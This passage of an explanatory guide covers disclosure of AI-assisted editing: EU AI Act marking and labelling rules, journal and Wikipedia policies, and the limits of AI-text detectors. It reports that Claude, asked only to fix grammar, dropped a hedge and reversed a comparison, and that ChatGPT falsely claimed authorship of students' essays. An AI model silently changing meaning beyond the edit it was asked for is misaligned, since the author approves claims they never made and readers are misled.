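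The note lists content changes first because an author may read only the top of the list. It must also separate some changes that a comparison program would show as a single edit. For example, changing "might of" to "would have" corrects the grammar but also removes the doubt, so an author who approves the edit to fix the grammar also approves the change in meaning.

Listing every changed comma would make the note for a whole report unreadable. Scholarly editors accept silent emendation, in which individual changes go unmarked, if the introduction declares the whole class of changes. A good compromise is for the note to report, for example, that the model expanded 14 contractions, using a count from the software, and to list only the content changes one by one.

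### What to tell readers

Readers of a newsletter don't need a table of edits. Readers who may treat the wording as evidence need more, and a short statement can cover it:

> A language model corrected spelling and punctuation in these interviews. An editor checked each change against the recording. The uncorrected transcripts are available on request.

This is more informative than "AI-assisted", which covers both a spelling check and a complete rewrite. The last sentence of the statement also matters because readers can't check a description of the edits if nobody has kept the original.

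### The European Union's marking duty

The European Union's AI Act has two rules that concern readers. Article 50(2) applies to providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. If their system generates or alters text, images, audio or video, they must mark its output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires the organisations and professionals who use such systems to put visible labels on some published text.

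The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the extra four months to a new Article 111(4). Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

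The duty does not apply where a system assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Commission has issued guidelines on when this exception applies. It approved their content on 20 July 2026 and left formal adoption until all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The download page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, but gives no separate adoption date. The examples here come from the July text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

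Providers can use several techniques, such as attaching metadata (information stored with a file) or adding a watermark. Metadata is lost when someone pastes the text into another document. A text watermark usually shifts the model's choices between likely words to form a pattern that software can later detect. Faithful copying and minimal correction leave the model almost no choice of words, so a watermark would either be too faint to detect or would have to change the wording. Without the exception, a provider might have to introduce drift into a proofread text in order to mark it.

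A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as one way to comply, also lets providers leave text under 200 tokens unwatermarked. William Fry points out that the Act itself contains no such threshold. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026, Anadolu news agency).

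### Where standard editing ends

The guidelines, annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example through small edits to readability and grammar. Editing goes further if it changes the content in a material way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission gives these examples for text and speech:

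| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Minor polishing that leaves substance, meaning, style and message unchanged | Paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning beyond grammar and minor polishing |
| Translating a text | Synthesising realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Transcribing a conversation | |
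| Changing the format | |

It is unclear whether a change of style alone requires a mark. Under the general definition, a material change that affects meaning, style *or* intent requires one, but the example of rewriting refers to changes to style, structure *and* meaning. If a model keeps every claim in a personal story but replaces the author's plain sentences with literary ones, the result needs a mark under the definition, but perhaps not under the example. The definition seems the better guide, because the Commission also lists style among the factors for deciding whether an alteration is substantial.

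Translation is exempt without any condition about quality or human checking, although it too can normalise a text. This is probably because a good translation preserves meaning. The Commission similarly justifies its last group of exempt examples, which includes transcripts, by saying that they do not alter the meaning. It's harder to see how this justifies exempting a transcript that contains sentences nobody spoke, or a translation that turns the victim of an accident into the culprit.

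### A grammar request that changes a claim

The grammar edit in which Claude dropped a student's "perhaps" and reversed a comparison is a good test of the exception.

Where one system can do both heavy and light editing, the European Commission exempts "content altered in a minor non-substantial manner", so whether an output needs a mark depends on how the text changed, not on how the request was worded. An output that reverses a comparison should carry a mark because the meaning has materially changed. If the model had only dropped "perhaps", the answer would be less certain, because the Commission asks whether the system has altered the meaning "significantly" and leaves that to a case-by-case assessment. The word might be padding in some texts, but it is a substantial part of the conclusion in an essay about whether America is ready for self-driving cars.

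The provider of a dedicated grammar checker could argue for a more lenient reading. The Act exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, and a grammar checker is still doing that when one of its corrections is wrong. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an isolated error, but much less so for a general chatbot that regularly rewrites sentences when people ask for a proofread.

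Either way, the provider has to decide automatically and immediately whether to mark each output. If it decides based on the user's request, it will leave the worst grammar edits unmarked. If it compares the two texts with embeddings, it will also miss many of them, because an edit that reverses an instruction can still leave the similarity score above 0.9. Marking everything would be safest legally, but it would mark essays as AI-manipulated even when a model had only fixed two commas.

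Even a correct mark would do little for the student. Article 50(2) concerns where content came from, and the Commission states that providers don't have to record a full history of its origin and modifications. Software could use the mark to detect that a model had altered the essay, but nobody would learn from it that the model had reversed the essay's argument.

### Visible labels on published text

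People reading a web page won't notice a machine-readable mark. Article 50(4) therefore requires a visible label when an organisation or professional publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The rule doesn't cover purely personal use, novels or most advertising copy.

A publisher doesn't need the label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The review must cover the substance and include at least a check of the facts. In the European Commission's view, a human check of only spelling and grammar doesn't qualify, and neither does a review by a second AI system.

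If a model substantively changes an article after the editor has signed it off, the exemption no longer applies. A newspaper that has a model tidy the prose as a last step before publication therefore risks losing the exemption. It should run the model first and have the editor read the result. This is good practice for any publisher, inside the EU or not, because otherwise nobody checks the model's changes.

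### Journals, Wikipedia and newsrooms

Scientific publishers disagree about which edits authors must declare. Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature*, requires no declaration for "AI assisted copy editing", which it defines broadly as improving readability and style and removing errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. Authors must agree that the edits reflect their original work. Elsevier asks authors to declare the use of AI in preparing a manuscript but exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. In a November 2023 policy, *Science* asked authors to mention AI writing aids in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and to give the full prompt in the methods section.

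So a researcher who has a model correct the grammar and rephrase some clumsy sentences would not have to declare this to *Nature*, would probably have to declare it to Elsevier, and would have had to give *Science* the prompt. The prompt is a useful record of what the author asked for, but it doesn't show what the model did. Nature's condition is stricter than it looks, because authors can't honestly agree that the edits reflect their work until they have seen every edit.

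Nature's definition is also wider than the Commission's. Nature lets authors use a model to change a paper's style and tone without declaring it, while the Commission's guidelines suggest that the provider should mark the same output. A reader with a detection tool could then find a mark on a paper whose authors had followed all the journal's rules.

In March 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. One exception lets editors ask a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The rule includes a warning that models may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. For example, if a model turns "may reduce" into "reduces", the footnote stays in place and makes the stronger claim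 look as well supported as the original.

Wikipedia also shows how to combine the two kinds of disclosure. Its software stores each version of an article and computes and shows the differences between any two. Each version is listed with a short summary by the person who made the edit. Readers can check the summary against the differences, and other editors quickly notice when somebody has described a major rewrite as "fixed typos".

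Newsrooms tend to rely more on human checks than on labels. In February 2025, the news site Semafor reported that *The New York Times* allowed staff to use AI tools to suggest edits, but not to draft an article or significantly revise one. In June 2025, the BBC announced a trial of "Style Assist", in which a model rewrites reports from local news partners in the BBC's house style and a senior journalist checks the result before publication. The tool is meant to normalise the text, so the journalist's main task is to make sure that it hasn't changed the claims or quotations.

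### Detecting edits without the original

A teacher or publisher usually has only the finished text and can't compute tracked changes without the original. They may therefore use a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. At best, a detector can recognise a style typical of models. It can't recover a deleted "perhaps", because the edited sentence contains no trace of it.

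Early detectors were bad at telling text a model had edited from text it had written. For *Almost AI, Almost Human* (February 2025), Saha and Feizi had models polish human-written texts to different degrees and ran twelve detectors on the resulting collection, APT-Eval, which has about 14,700 samples. The detectors often flagged texts after the lightest polishing and could not reliably tell light polishing from heavy. GLTR, an old detector based on how predictable each word is, flagged about 7% of the untouched human texts, but about 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished after being told to make extremely minor changes.

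These are not false alarms if the detector was meant to flag any text that a model had touched. But it was badly wrong if it was meant to flag only text that a model wrote, which is what an accusation usually means. The levels of polishing also describe the instruction more than the result, and a model asked for tiny changes may have made larger ones.

Newer tools try to measure how much a model has changed. Thai, Emi and colleagues describe one in *EditLens* (October 2025). Most of the team worked at Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection. They built it in three steps:

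1. They collected human texts and had models edit them, keeping both versions.
2. They scored how far each edited version had moved from its original, using measures of similarity that they had checked against human judgements.
3. They trained a model to predict that score from the edited version alone.

EditLens therefore needs original texts during training but not when someone uses it. The researchers report an F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, of 94.7% for sorting texts into two classes and 90.4% for sorting them into human, AI-generated and mixed. An F1 of 94.7% could mean, for example, that about one in twenty flagged texts is wrongly flagged and about one in twenty texts that should be flagged is missed. This is a large improvement on tools that can only label text "human" or "AI". But the results come from the tool's developers, and readers can't tell from a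 single F1 score how often the tool flags text by people who used no model.

EditLens is trained to predict similarity, so it has the same weakness as similarity measures and would probably give a very low score to a one-word edit that reversed a conclusion.

Identifying which sentences a model has edited is harder still, because a sentence contains far less evidence than an essay. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, reported in 2023 that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written sentences, compared with under 1% of whole documents. At that rate, it would flag an average of two sentences in a 50-sentence essay written entirely by a student. More than half of the wrongly flagged sentences were next to machine-written ones. Highlighting in a mixed document is therefore least reliable near the edits, where a teacher would most want to know who wrote what.

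### When a detector accuses someone

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many unfair accusations if a lot of people use models for proofreading. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students write their essays without a model, 400 write their own and have a model proofread them, and 100 have a model write everything. These figures and the next ones are invented.

| Essays | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
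|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Written by the student, proofread by a model | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Written by a model | 100 | 95% | 95 |

The detector flags 180 essays, but nearly half of the accused students, 85 of them, wrote their own work. Its developer could still truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 1% on purely human writing. Whether the 80 proofread essays broke a rule depends on the rule, which the detector doesn't take into account.

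The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays machine-written. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary more like a native speaker's, the rate fell to about 12%. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, so they flagged plain human English more often than text ChatGPT had embellished. Detectors have improved since then, and a new test would be needed to know whether the result holds for current ones. But people writing in a second language have some of the best reasons to ask a model to proofread their work, so even a detector that no longer penalises simple vocabulary may still flag it.

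Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text is worse than using a detector, because a chatbot normally has no record of other people's conversations. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and put the students' grades in doubt after it answered yes. At least one student cleared their name with Google Docs time stamps.

The EU's marks will help in some cases, but they don't settle who wrote a text. A mark can show that a particular system produced or altered the text, but the provider may have marked a light edit as a precaution. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because the text may be too short to need one, the output may fall within the editing exception, or the author may have pasted the words without their metadata.

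A detector's result is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't enough to justify a penalty. Useful evidence includes dated drafts, the document's version history, the prompt, and the author's ability to explain the argument, none of which a detector has. An author who keeps the original can compare it with the edited text to show exactly what the model changed. The person judging the case can then decide whether the rules allowed those changes, which can't be determined from a detector's score for the finished text.
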